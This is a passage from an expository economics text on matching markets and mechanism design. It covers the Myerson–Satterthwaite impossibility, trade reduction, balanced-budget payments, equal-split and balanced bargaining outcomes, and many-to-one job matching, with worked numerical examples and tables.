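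A cruder safeguard is to cap the values buyers may report. If nobody may claim Carl is worth more than 12, Ann's lie can raise his payment only from 9 to 11. But the cap has to be above every honest value, so the platform needs some idea of what its users would really pay.

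## Can a platform that must not lose money come close?

Even if nobody colludes, few platforms can pay 11 to secure a surplus of 13. A platform without outside money might settle for Bayesian truthfulness, which requires honesty to be best only on average. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that meet this standard, always sum to zero and lead to the best matching. However, some agents expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that in general no other rule with these properties can avoid this.

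### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite study a seller who owns one item and a buyer who may want it. Each trader knows only the distribution of the other's value or cost. The two numbers are independent, their ranges overlap, and any number in each range can occur. No rule can then do all of the following:

- let the two trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost
- ensure that no trader, knowing their own value or cost, expects to lose by taking part
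- give the seller exactly what the buyer pays
- make honesty each trader's best policy on average

The simplest case shows why. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the two trade whenever they should, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*, the chance that the cost is lower. Let *U(v)* be this buyer's average payoff from honesty. If the buyer claims a lower value *w*, the two trade with probability *w*, on the terms meant for a buyer with value *w*. The buyer then gets *U(w)* plus an extra *v − w* whenever they trade. Honesty is best only if *U(v)* is at least that much, and a buyer with value *w* who considers claiming *v* gives the opposite limit:

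*(v − w)w ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)v*

When *v* and *w* are close, both limits are nearly the same, so the payoff must rise at the rate *v*. Adding up these increases from zero gives *U(v) = U(0) + v²/2*. *U(0)* cannot be negative, or a buyer with value 0 would stay away, so buyers must get at least 1/6 on average, the mean of *v²/2*. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost *c* must get at least *(1 − c)²/2*, which also averages 1/6.

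The traders therefore need 1/3 between them. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by 1/3 on average, so trade creates only 1/6. Somebody has to add the other 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the missing amount for any pair of distributions:

*subsidy = ∫ Pr(value > t) × Pr(cost < t) dt,*

with *t* running from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. Here the integrand is *(1 − t)t*, and the integral is again 1/6.

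The theorem also covers haggling, because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a platform could ask both traders what the good is worth to them and then implement the outcome they would have reached in equilibrium. Neither would have a reason to lie, so a truthful rule can produce any result that bargaining can.

Gaps in the distributions of cost and value can remove the problem. If the seller's cost is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

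### Why more traders do not remove the problem

Segal and Whinston (2016), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, traced the impossibility to the core. This let them extend it to larger markets without computing any integrals, provided two conditions hold.

The first, which resembles an assumption of Delacrétaz and colleagues, is that each agent might turn out to be someone whom the best matching always leaves out, such as a seller whose cost exceeds every buyer's value. The platform cannot take money from such an agent, so a truthful rule must leave each agent, on average, with at least what that agent adds to the total surplus.

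The second condition is that the core sometimes contains more than one division of the surplus. Every core division gives each agent at most what he or she adds to the surplus, and when there are several divisions, at least one gives some agent less. The amounts that the agents add therefore total more than the surplus, so the platform cannot cover them. In the running example they total 24, and the surplus is 13. With a single buyer and a single seller, each adds the whole gain from their trade, so the subsidy needed equals all the expected gains, as it did above.

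The first condition can fail when people share ownership. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with fairly equal shares in an asset can assign it efficiently without a subsidy. Each partner might end up either buying or selling, so nobody is sure to be left out. This solution is not available in a market with separate buyers and sellers.

The platform can also avoid a loss if it knows roughly how large the surplus is. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, studies rules under which truthful reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. With *n* agents, the platform needs to know a number *r* such that the total surplus is either zero or between *r(n − 1)/n* and *r*. It can then give every agent the total surplus minus *r(n − 1)/n*. If the platform in the running example knows that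 the surplus is between 10.5 and 14, each of the four gets 13 − 10.5 = 2.5, and the platform keeps 3. This outcome is not stable, because Ann and Carl get 5 between them and could create 8 on their own. For payments to sum to exactly zero, the platform would have to know the surplus exactly.

### Giving up some trades

In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best rule without a subsidy allows trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. An ordinary bargaining game gives the same result. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for *2c/3 + 1/4* and the buyer offers *2v/3 + 1/12*, so even a seller with zero cost asks for 1/4.

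| Rule | When the two trade | Expected gains | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Value above 1/2 and cost below it | 1/8 | 75% |
| A coin toss decides who makes a final offer | The other trader accepts | 1/8 | 75% |
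| Rule that earns a broker the most | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price has the advantage that honesty is best whatever the other trader does. The last row shows that a broker who maximises profit, rather than just breaking even, wastes half the gains from trade.

Other distributions can be less favourable. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule without a subsidy always achieves at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed for every pair of distributions. The previous best guarantee was about 32%. In their worst cases, the lowest cost and the highest value are especially likely. The platform earns money when a seller with the lowest cost trades with a buyer with the highest value, and it can use that money to support other trades involving one of these extremes.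 Trades between a seller with an intermediate cost and a buyer with an intermediate value do not happen.

The guarantee of one half also holds when several buyers and sellers compete. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends it to matching markets in which each agent has one private value or cost. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, raise it to about 72% if the distributions of the buyers' values have a regular shape, as the uniform distribution does. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, allow values and costs to depend on the partner, as in the assignment game, where Ann values Carl and Dora differently. The guarantee is again one half, and the payments balance exactly for every set of reports.

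The proof by Bergemann and colleagues shows that a good rule exists without describing it. A platform could compute the best rule by linear programming, but the problem grows very quickly with the number of agents. Rules that let one side make the offers are simpler but have a weaker guarantee. In matching markets where each agent has a single value or cost, *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) puts that guarantee at 1/e, or about 37%.

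All these rules except the fixed price require the platform to know how values and costs are distributed, and even a fixed price is hard to set well without that knowledge. Trade reduction, which comes from McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, requires no such knowledge. It applies to identical goods, such as the horses in Böhm-Bawerk's market. The six keenest buyers there value a horse at $30, $28, $26, $24, $22 and $21, and the six cheapest sellers have costs of $10, $11, $15, $17, $20 and $21.50. A simplified version of the rule works as follows:

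1. The platform finds the best matching, which here has five trades. The fifth buyer's value is $22 and the fifth seller's cost is $20.
2. It cancels the fifth trade.
3. The other four buyers each pay $22, and the other four sellers each receive $20.

No trader sets their own price, so truthful reporting is best for each trader whatever the others report. The fifth buyer could get a horse by bidding $25, but the buyer with a value of $24 would then drop to fifth place and set the price at $24, which is more than the horse is worth to the buyer who bid $25. The cancelled trade is the least valuable of the *q* efficient trades, so the rule loses at most 1/*q* of the surplus. Here the surplus falls from $57 to $55, of which the platform keeps $8.

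Under McAfee's full rule, the platform first tries a single price of $21.25, halfway between the sixth buyer's value and the sixth seller's cost. The fifth pair would accept this price, so all five trades go ahead and the platform keeps nothing. The platform cancels the fifth trade only if that pair would refuse the price.

When the rule does cancel a trade, the platform's share can be large. If two buyers each value a good at 100 and two sellers have no costs, only one pair trades, and the platform keeps all of the 100 that the buyer pays. *SBBA* (2016) gives a similar example, points out that traders might leave for a competing exchange, and develops a variant in which the sellers receive everything the buyers pay. *MUDA* (2017) extends McAfee's approach to traders with several units.

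Trade reduction does not help when only one trade is worthwhile, because it cancels that trade. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018) therefore combines it with final offers. Its mechanism lets only the best pair make offers, and it limits the price so that neither trader can gain by lying to get into that position. If the mechanism simply switched to offers whenever only one trade was efficient, a buyer excluded by trade reduction could bid lower, make the second trade look worthless, and get another chance at the offer stage.

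They also extend trade reduction to markets where some pairs cannot trade. They sort agents into classes whose members can trade with exactly the same people. If nobody can trade with more than *d* classes, and the best matching uses at least *q* agents from every class that trades at all, the rule keeps a share of at least 1 − *d*/*q*. With two classes of possible partners and ten active traders in each class, the bound is 80%. But a buyer must still value all compatible sellers equally, so the result does not cover Ann.

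Every rule that cancels worthwhile trades is unstable. In the horse market, the fifth buyer and seller could trade privately at $21. So could any buyer who pays $22 and any seller who receives $20, since they would split the $2 the platform keeps. A platform can use trade reduction only if it can keep its users from dealing directly. McAfee's single price of $21.25 is an equilibrium price, so no buyer and seller could both do better by trading privately.

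### Giving up guaranteed participation

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments work like VCG payments, except that each agent bears the expected effect of his or her report on the others, calculated before the others report, instead of the actual effect. This amount depends only on the agent's own report, so the platform can collect it from the others, or pay it to them, without affecting their incentives.

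In the uniform case, a buyer who reports *v* imposes an expected cost of *v²/2* on the seller, because the seller trades with probability *v* and has an average cost of *v/2* when they trade. A seller who reports *c* gives the buyer an expected value of *(1 − c²)/2*. The buyer pays the seller both amounts, and the seller returns a fixed 1/4 so that the two sides fare equally well:

*payment from buyer to seller = 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2*

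The buyer pays this whether or not they trade. Apart from amounts the report does not affect, a buyer with value *v* who reports *r* gets *vr − r²/2* on average, which is highest at *r = v*. A similar calculation shows that the seller also does best by reporting truthfully. They trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and the platform neither makes nor loses money.

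The buyer's average payoff is *v²/2 − 1/12*, which is negative for values below about 0.41. Sellers with costs above about 0.59 also expect to lose, so about two-fifths of the traders on each side would rather stay away. Changing the fixed sum would only shift the loss from one side to the other, because the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest cost always lose a combined 1/6, the same amount as the missing subsidy.

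Before the traders learn their value or cost, each expects to gain 1/12, so both would agree to the rule. The payments might therefore suit a club or long-term contract that people join before they know what they will need, provided the platform can enforce the agreement.

The matching is the best one, but the payments do not produce stable outcomes. If the buyer's value is 0.3 and the seller's cost is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.115 without getting the item and would rather be unmatched. If the value is 0.5 and the cost is 0.4, the seller gives up the item for 0.295 and would rather keep it.

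A similar adjustment helps platforms that do not force anyone to join. Liu, Qin and Wang show how to turn payments that cover their costs on average into payments that sum to zero every time. Each agent's payment then varies with how far the others' payments differ from the expected amount. The agent cannot influence this difference, so honesty remains best, and nobody expects to do worse than before. An agent may still lose in a particular case, and the method requires values and costs to be independent.

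### Giving up exact truthfulness

A third option is to keep the best matching, balance the payments, and accept that some agents can gain by lying. David Parkes, Jayant Kalagnanam and Marta Eső proposed in 2001 that an exchange should choose the payments nearest to the VCG payments among those that balance and leave nobody worse off for taking part. The distance can be measured in several ways, and they favoured a threshold rule, which reduces every VCG payoff by the same amount but never below zero.

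In the running example, the VCG payoffs add up to 11 too much, so each of the four gives up 2.75:

| | Ann | Bob | Carl | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payoffs | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Threshold rule | 4.25 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 13 |
| Nearest stable payoffs | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13 |

The reduction in an agent's payoff also limits what the agent can gain by lying. Under the threshold rule, an agent who lies gets at most what the same lie would bring under VCG payments, which is no more than the agent would get under VCG by reporting truthfully. Each of the four agents can therefore gain at most 2.75. Carl, for example, gains 2.25 by reporting a cost of 8 instead of 2, which raises his payoff from 4.25 to 6.5. The threshold rule makes the largest reduction as small as possible, which is a good reason to choose it if the platform does not know who is likely to lie.

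But the outcome is not stable. Bob and Dora get 4.5 between them and could create 5 by trading privately, because the rule has moved 0.5 from their trade to Ann and Carl's. The platform can avoid this by choosing only among stable payoffs. If it measures distance by adding up the squared reductions, the nearest stable payoffs are always those at the halfway prices that Solymosi studied, which here are 6 for Carl and 3.5 for Dora. In this example, those prices also split each pair's surplus equally. The largest reduction rises only slightly, from 2.75 to 3.

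Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, says that a market that gives up truthfulness keeps efficiency, balance and voluntary participation. This overstates what remains if traders are strategic and have private information. The platform then picks the best matching for untrue reports, and by the revelation principle no equilibrium can have all three properties in the cases that Myerson and Satterthwaite cover. Payments near the VCG level are still useful if agents don't bother to lie for a small gain, or cannot tell which lie would help them. Carl, for example, risks losing a sale worth 4.25 if he exaggerates too much.

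### What changes in a large market

All three sacrifices are smaller when the core is small, but adding agents does not always shrink the core. With 100 copies each of Ann, Bob, Carl and Dora, every buyer still has a seller and the stable prices do not change, so the VCG deficit is 100 times as large, at 1,100.

If one more Bob joins, one of the Bobs has to go without. No other Bob can then do better than he does, because he would offer that Bob's seller more. All the Doras therefore charge 6, and the Carls charge between 8 and 9. The extra buyer reduces the deficit to 100. The Carls' price can still vary by 1 because an Ann would pay 3 more for a Carl than for a Dora, a Bob would pay 2 more, and no buyer would pay an amount in between.

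Such gaps close only if agents' tastes vary. Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame's result on markets with a continuum of agents describes the limit, but not how quickly a finite market approaches it. Yash Kanoria, Daniela Saban and Jay Sethuraman studied that speed. In their model, every agent belongs to one of a fixed number of types. The value of a match is an amount set by the two types plus two random terms, one for each partner's taste for the other's type. Ann might like plumbers more than Bob does, but she likes all plumbers equally.

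If *K* is the number of types on the side that has more of them, the average range of an agent's core payoffs shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*^(1/*K*), apart from logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of agents. It can be this slow. Ignoring constants, the rate for 10,000 agents is 1/10,000 with one type, 1/100 with two and 1/10 with four. More types slow the shrinkage because the agents' random tastes have to fill a space with one dimension per type, and the same number of agents covers a higher-dimensional space more thinly. If every seller is a separate type, as on a platform for highly specialised work, the bound guarantees almost no shrinkage.

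Identical goods are the most favourable case, and for uniform values and costs, where Yoon set an upper limit on the deficit, we can work it out exactly. With *n* buyers and *n* sellers, the 2*n* values and costs divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2*n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The equilibrium prices fill the middle gap, and on average *n*/2 pairs trade. By the formula of Delacrétaz and colleagues, the expected VCG deficit is *n*/2 × 1/(2*n* + 1):

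| Buyers and sellers on each side | Expected surplus | Expected deficit | Deficit as a share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.381 | 0.238 | 10% |
| 100 | 24.876 | 0.249 | 1% |

The first row shows the deficit of 1/6 from Myerson and Satterthwaite. As the market grows, the deficit falls as a share of the surplus, at the rate 1/*n*, but its size rises towards 1/4. The price gap narrows, but the platform has to cover it on more trades.

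Loertscher and Mezzetti (2019), in *The deficit on each trade in a Vickrey double auction*, proved that this also holds beyond the uniform case, in markets for an identical good where each trader may buy or sell several units. On every trade, the platform loses at least the gap between the highest and the lowest equilibrium price. In a large market, the total deficit is at least the equilibrium price divided by the elasticity of excess supply, which measures how fast supply outgrows demand as the price rises. In the uniform market, the price is 1/2, and a price rise of 1% raises supply by 1% and cuts demand by 1%, so the elasticity is 2 and the bound is 1/4, the same as the limit in the table. If goods differ and the core shrinks more slowly, the total deficit may keep growing, though more slowly than the surplus.

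Rules without a deficit also do better in large markets, but not all of them approach full efficiency. McAfee's rule does, at a rate of 1/*n*. *The Power of Two-sided Recruitment in Two-sided Markets* (2023) shows that, under mild conditions, a platform using trade reduction can also reach any fixed share of the original market's gains by recruiting a fixed number of extra buyers and sellers. Tossing a coin to decide which side makes the offers does not approach full efficiency as the market grows. Babaioff and colleagues calculate that in large uniform markets the side making the offers asks for too much, so only about a third of the agents trade instead of half. The rule then yields gains of about 2*n*/9 out of a possible *n*/4, or 89%.

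A large platform could also keep the VCG payments and charge a fee on each trade. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers in the uniform market, about 50 pairs trade, so a fee of 0.0025 from each trader would cover the expected deficit of 0.25. If the platform subtracts the fee from each buyer's value and adds it to each seller's cost before it computes the matching, truthful reporting remains each trader's best choice whatever the others report. The only trades lost are those worth less than 0.005, and no buyer and seller could gain more than 0.005 by dealing privately. The platform breaks even only on average, so it needs a reserve for times when the price gap is wide.

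## Does splitting each pair's gains equally solve the problem?

In the running example, the halfway prices happen to split each pair's surplus equally. A platform could make the equal split its rule. It would then not have to work out equilibrium prices, because each price would depend only on the two people who trade. Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, studied such a rule for platforms that learn what their users want by trial and error.

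### A price halfway between value and cost

Cen and Shah call the payment between two partners a balanced transfer:

*payment an agent receives = ½ × (partner's value for the match − agent's own value for the match)*

The partner who values the match more therefore pays the other. In the paper's example, an athlete who wants lessons more than the coach wants to give them offers to pay more. A seller's value for a match is the negative of the seller's cost, so the price is halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Ann pays Carl (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and Bob pays Dora (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5.

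If partners split their surplus equally, both get the same amount from their match. Ann would get 4 from Carl and 3 from Dora, while Carl would get 4 from Ann and 3 from Bob. Equal splitting removes the conflict in Roth's example, where the men and the women preferred different stable matchings. With the values used earlier, each pair creates a surplus of 5 in the men's favourite matching and 4 in the women's favourite. With equal splitting, all four people prefer the men's favourite, because each gets 2.5 instead of 2.

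If no two pairs create the same surplus, there is only one stable matching. The pair with the highest surplus must be together in any stable matching, because each partner is the other's favourite. The same is then true of the best pair among the remaining agents, and so on until nobody is left to match. Cen and Shah prove uniqueness by showing that deferred acceptance produces the same matching whichever side proposes. If some surpluses are equal, the platform needs a consistent way to break ties.

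Always taking the best remaining pair finds the best matching in the running example, but it can fail when a valuable pair uses up two agents whom others need:

| | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 10 | 9 |
| Second buyer | 9 | 1 |

The rule matches the first buyer with the first seller. The other two create 1, so the total is 11, while the best matching creates 9 + 9 = 18. In the market with three houses, the equal split would likewise keep the $9,000 pair together and create at most $14,000 of the possible $16,000.

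Cen and Shah show that the rule never loses more than half of the best total. If the rule doesn't choose a pair from the best matching, at least one of the two has a partner with whom he or she creates at least as much. We can therefore assign every pair in the best matching to a chosen pair that shares a member with it and creates at least as much. A chosen pair has two members, so at most two pairs are assigned to it, and the best total is at most twice the rule's total. The loss can be close to half. For example, if the four surpluses were 10, 9.9, 9.9 and 0, the rule would create 10 out of a possible 19.8.

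### Which deals can a dissatisfied pair make?

Shapley and Shubik proved that a stable matching always has the highest total surplus. A stable rule can waste almost half of that surplus in Cen and Shah's model because they use a weaker notion of stability, in which a buyer and a seller who leave their partners for each other must also split their surplus equally. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) points out this difference and returns to the classical definition, under which the two may agree on any price.

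Suppose a buyer can create a surplus of 10 with one seller and 8 with another. Under the equal split, the buyer gets 5 from the first seller and would get only 4 from the second, so the first match passes the weaker test. But the second seller, who is unmatched and gets nothing, would accept 1 and leave the buyer 7. Because the sellers compete, the buyer must get at least 8 in any outcome that is stable in the sense of Shapley and Shubik.

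An equal split also passes the stronger test if no buyer and seller from different pairs could gain by trading with each other. Each has half of their own pair's surplus, so they could gain if their joint surplus is more than the average of the two pairs' surpluses. In the running example, that average is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, while Ann and Dora could create only 6, as could Bob and Carl, so the equal split is stable in both senses. In the market with surpluses of 10, 9, 9 and 1, the average is 5.5, and a buyer and a seller who left their partners could create 9. No other prices would make that matching stable, because it doesn't maximize total surplus.

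Another rule in Cen and Shah's paper shows how easy the weaker test can be to pass. If a platform charges all agents their entire reported value for a match, nobody appears to gain anything from any partner, and every matching is stable. They conclude that users may stay on a platform without being happy with it. They also describe prices so far apart that all buyers rank the sellers by price alone. These prices leave only one stable matching but do not guarantee any particular share of the possible surplus.

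The weaker test is reasonable if a law or an enforceable contract fixes the terms of every match. It is less suitable for clients and freelancers who can contact each other directly, because they can agree on any price.

### Why the equal split rewards false reports

The equal split prevents the manipulation Rosa used in the market without money. If she refuses Paul, Quentin still prefers Sonia, with whom he creates 5 instead of 4, and Rosa ends up alone. But she can now benefit from understating how much she likes Paul. If she claims he is worth 0 to her instead of 1, the rule raises his payment to her from 1.5 to 2.

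Ann can do the same. If she reports that Carl is worth 8.5 to her instead of 10, she and Carl still appear to create a gain of 6.5, more than any other pair, so she keeps him. The price falls from 6 to (8.5 + 2)/2 = 5.25. In general, a buyer who understates a value lowers the price by half the understatement, as long as the partner stays the same.

Ann's best lie goes further and changes the matching:

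| Ann's reported value for Carl | Ann's reported value for Dora | Ann's seller | Price | Ann's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 7 (true) | Carl | 6 | 4 |
| 8.50 | 7 | Carl | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 8.01 | 7 | Carl | 5.005 | 4.995 |
| 0 | 1.01 | Dora | 1.005 | 5.995 |

In the last row, Bob and Carl appear to be the best pair, which leaves Dora with no other buyer, so Ann gets Dora for barely more than Dora's cost. The total surplus falls from 13 to 12. Carl can gain just as much by claiming a cost of 7.99, which sends Ann to Dora and lets him sell to Bob at 7.995. At equilibrium prices, well-informed liars left the matching unchanged, but with equal splitting the most profitable lies make it worse. The lies are also risky, since Ann gets nobody if she reports a value for Dora below Dora's cost.

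Cen and Shah leave strategy-proofness to future work. Their result is that one matching is stable for whatever values the agents report, but a platform cannot tell from it whether those values are true.

### Sharing what the match actually produces

Ann gains by lying because the platform calculates the split from her report. Some matches produce a surplus that can be measured afterwards, such as the income from a patent or the harvest from a field. If partners share the measured amount, a false report no longer changes the split. It can still change who is matched with whom, because someone who overstates their ability may get a better partner.

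In *On the Importance of Uniform Sharing Rules for Efficient Matching*, Dizdar and Moldovanu (2016) study which ways of sharing let a platform correct this second problem with payments at the time of matching. In their model, each agent privately knows their own attributes, and a pair's surplus depends on the attributes of both partners. As in the ascending auction, honesty must be best for each agent when the others are honest, so the platform doesn't need to estimate how attributes are distributed.

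If every pair shares its surplus in the same fixed proportion, VCG-style payments are enough. Suppose the proportion is one half. The platform chooses the matching with the highest total surplus and sets the payments so that

*agent's payoff = ½ × (total surplus − the highest total surplus without the agent).*

As with ordinary VCG payments, the agent then wants the same matching as the platform. An agent who already has half of his or her own pair's surplus owes the platform the difference:

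| | Half of own pair's surplus | Charge | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Bob | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Carl | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Dora | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If Ann now lies to get Dora, she gets half of 6, which is 3, and pays no charge, so she loses 0.5.

The platform makes a profit of 1, whereas full VCG payments to both sides would cost it 11. Each agent now needs only half of what he or she adds to the market, because the equal split leaves an agent only half of any gain from a better match. Under these payments, nobody receives money from the platform, so Ann and Carl cannot take money from it by exaggerating together. Dizdar and Moldovanu note that a mechanism of this kind always leaves the platform a surplus when every pair creates positive value.

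But the outcome is not stable in Shapley and Shubik's sense, because Ann and Carl together keep 7 and could create 8 by dealing privately. The platform cannot just return the money, since no payments that make honesty best for every combination of attributes can always sum to zero. If the attributes are independent, payments that make honesty best on average can sum to zero without anyone expecting to lose by taking part.

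The more surprising part of the paper is the converse. To see why other ways of sharing fail, suppose that buyers get half of any surplus up to 8 but only a fifth of a larger one. There are two buyers and two sellers. The second buyer can create 6 with the first seller or 3 with the second. The first buyer could be either of two types:

| First buyer's type | Surplus with first seller | Surplus with second seller | Best partner for the market | Share from first seller | Share from second seller |
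|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 6 | First seller (10 + 3 beats 6 + 6) | 2 | 3 |
| Weak | 6 | 4 | Second seller (4 + 6 beats 6 + 3) | 3 | 2 |

The platform has to reward the strong type with at least 1 for taking the first seller. The weak type already prefers the first seller, so it would claim to be strong to collect the reward. If the buyer got half of every surplus, the strong type would gain 2 more from the first seller than from the second, and the weak type would gain 1 more. A charge of 1.5 for the first seller would then match each type with the right seller.

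Dizdar and Moldovanu prove that this problem is general if attributes have at least two dimensions and the surplus depends on how well the partners fit together. A platform that wants the best matching, whichever side of the market has more agents, must fix each side's percentage of the surplus across all possible matches. It may also add an amount that is the same for all matches. The percentage can be anything from 0 to 100.

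The proof considers cases where two matchings tie for best. A slight change in an agent's attributes can make either matching better, so the agent's own preference must switch at the same point. The agent's share must therefore change in proportion to the surplus around every tie. When attributes have two or more dimensions, there are enough ties to link all possible matches, so the proportion must be the same everywhere.

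More ways of splitting the surplus work if a single number describes each agent and better partners are worth more to better agents. The split then only has to keep this true of the amount each side receives. For example, if ability and quality both run from 0 to 1 and the surplus is their product, the firm's share could rise gradually from 50% in the worst matches to 60% in the best.

Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004 that a fixed proportion is also unnecessary if the platform can pay agents a second time, after it learns how every match turned out. Dizdar and Moldovanu consider such payments unrealistic here because partners could agree to misreport their results.

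Uniform shares are common in practice. Under German law, a university researcher gets 30% of the profit from an invention and the university gets 70%, whatever the circumstances. In many rural economies, landlord and tenant each take about half of the crop, and the French and Italian words for sharecropping mean a 50-50 split. Dizdar and Moldovanu offer their theorem as a possible explanation. The theorem explains the uniformity better than theories based on risk or effort, but it isn't clear that these markets use the matching payments it assumes. Custom, or a wish to avoid haggling, could also produce the pattern.

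### Splitting what is left after outside offers

When agents can bargain freely, an equal split ignores one of the main things they bargain over, which is what each could get elsewhere. Rochford (1984), in *Symmetrically pairwise-bargained allocations in an assignment market*, proposed a split that takes this into account. An agent's outside option is the most he or she could get from another partner who must end up no worse off than now, or zero if that is higher. Partners first receive their outside options and then divide the rest equally:

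*payoff = own outside option + ½ × (pair's surplus − both partners' outside options)*

Suppose a buyer can create gains of 10 with one seller and 8 with another. The buyer's outside option is 8, because the second seller would otherwise earn nothing. The first seller's outside option is zero. The buyer and the first seller split the remaining 2 equally, so the buyer gets 9 and the seller gets 1.

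In a larger market, outside options depend on what everybody else gets, so all the pairs must balance at once. Rochford imagined partners who renegotiate in response to the other pairs' latest terms. If we start from the buyer-optimal payoffs in the running example, Ann can get 6 from Dora and Carl can get 1 from Bob. Ann and Carl split the remaining 1 of their surplus equally, so Ann's payoff drops from 7 to 6.5. Carl's gain then weakens Bob's bargaining position with Dora, and further rounds bring Ann's payoff towards 6 and Bob's towards 4.5.

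Those are not the only balanced payoffs. Carl's price can be anything from 4 to 8, as long as Dora's is exactly 2.5 lower:

| | Carl's price | Dora's price | Ann | Bob | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for buyers | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Halfway | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Best for sellers | 8 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

Balance fixes the difference between the two prices at the middle of its stable range, but leaves most of the conflict between buyers and sellers unresolved. Roth and Sotomayor (1988), in *Interior points in the core of two-sided matching markets*, proved that balanced payoffs always exist and form a lattice, as the full set of stable payoffs does. One balanced outcome is therefore best for every buyer and worst for every seller.

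Moldovanu, in *Stable Bargained Equilibria for Assignment Games Without Side Payments*, extends the idea to markets where money does not transfer payoff one for one, and Tejada and Rafels, in *Symmetrically multilateral-bargained allocations in multi-sided assignment markets*, extend it to markets with more than two sides. Kleinberg and Tardos (2008) showed that in networks, where agents need not fall into buyers and sellers, a balanced outcome exists whenever a stable one does. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2015), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, found that agents can reach a balanced outcome quickly, without a central platform, by repeatedly adjusting their offers to their best alternatives. The result assumes that agents follow a set procedure and do not try to mislead one another.

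The halfway prices take outside options into account in a simpler way. Gerald Thompson recommended them in 1981 as fair prices that favour neither side. According to Solymosi, they also ensure that if one pair becomes more productive and nothing else changes, neither of its members ends up with less.

One of Solymosi's examples shows how the three ways of splitting can differ. The first seller has a cost of 20 and the second a cost of 22. The first buyer values both goods at 26, and the second values them at 22 and 25. Each buyer should get the seller of the same number:

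| Rule | First seller's price | Second seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 23 | 23.50 |
| Halfway between lowest and highest stable prices | 22.50 | 23.50 |
| Balanced with outside options | 22 | 23.50 |

The first buyer could create 4 with the second seller, while the first seller could create only 2 with the second buyer. An equal split gives the buyer nothing extra for this stronger position. The halfway price gives the buyer something extra, and the balanced price gives more. All three price lists are stable here.

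Neither compromise makes anyone truthful in these examples, because each leaves all the agents below their best stable payoff, but the gain from lying differs. Suppose the first seller's cost in Solymosi's example is 22 and he claims that it is 23. The halfway price for his good rises by half a unit, while the balanced price rises by two-thirds of a unit, from 23 to about 23.67. Solymosi reports the two-thirds gain for the nucleolus, a compromise from cooperative game theory that coincides with the balanced outcome in this market. He conjectures that no rule that always picks equilibrium prices can keep the gain below half of the misstatement in every market. He also suspects that the nucleolus does worse as the range of stable prices gains dimensions, with a worst-case gain of two-thirds of the misstatement in two dimensions and three-quarters in three.

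## Does the result survive when a firm hires several workers?

Ann and Bob each want one seller, but a firm usually needs several workers, and one worker's value may depend on who else the firm hires. Kelso and Crawford's *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (1982) extended the assignment game to such labour markets. Each firm places a value on every group of workers it could hire, and each worker takes at most one job. Firms act as buyers and workers as sellers, so low wages favour firms and high wages favour workers. Stability now also requires that no firm could form a group of current or new workers at wages that make the firm and all of those workers better off.

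Atay, Núñez and Solymosi (2025), in *On the vertices of the core of a many-to-one assignment game*, give an example with two firms and three workers who have no costs. The first firm has two vacancies and the second has one. A group's value to a firm is the sum of its members' values:

| | First worker | Second worker | Third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first firm | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Value to the second firm | 7 | 6 | 4 |
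| Lowest equilibrium wage | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest equilibrium wage | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The best matching gives the first two workers to the first firm and the third to the second firm, for a total of 18. The second firm must not want to swap its worker for either of the others, so the first worker must earn at least 3 more than the third, and the second at least 2 more than the third. No condition directly links the wages of the first two workers, because the same firm employs both.

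In this example, as in the assignment game, stable wages exist and each side has a list of stable wages that all its members like best. Neither result is guaranteed without restrictions on how firms value groups of workers.

### Gross substitutes

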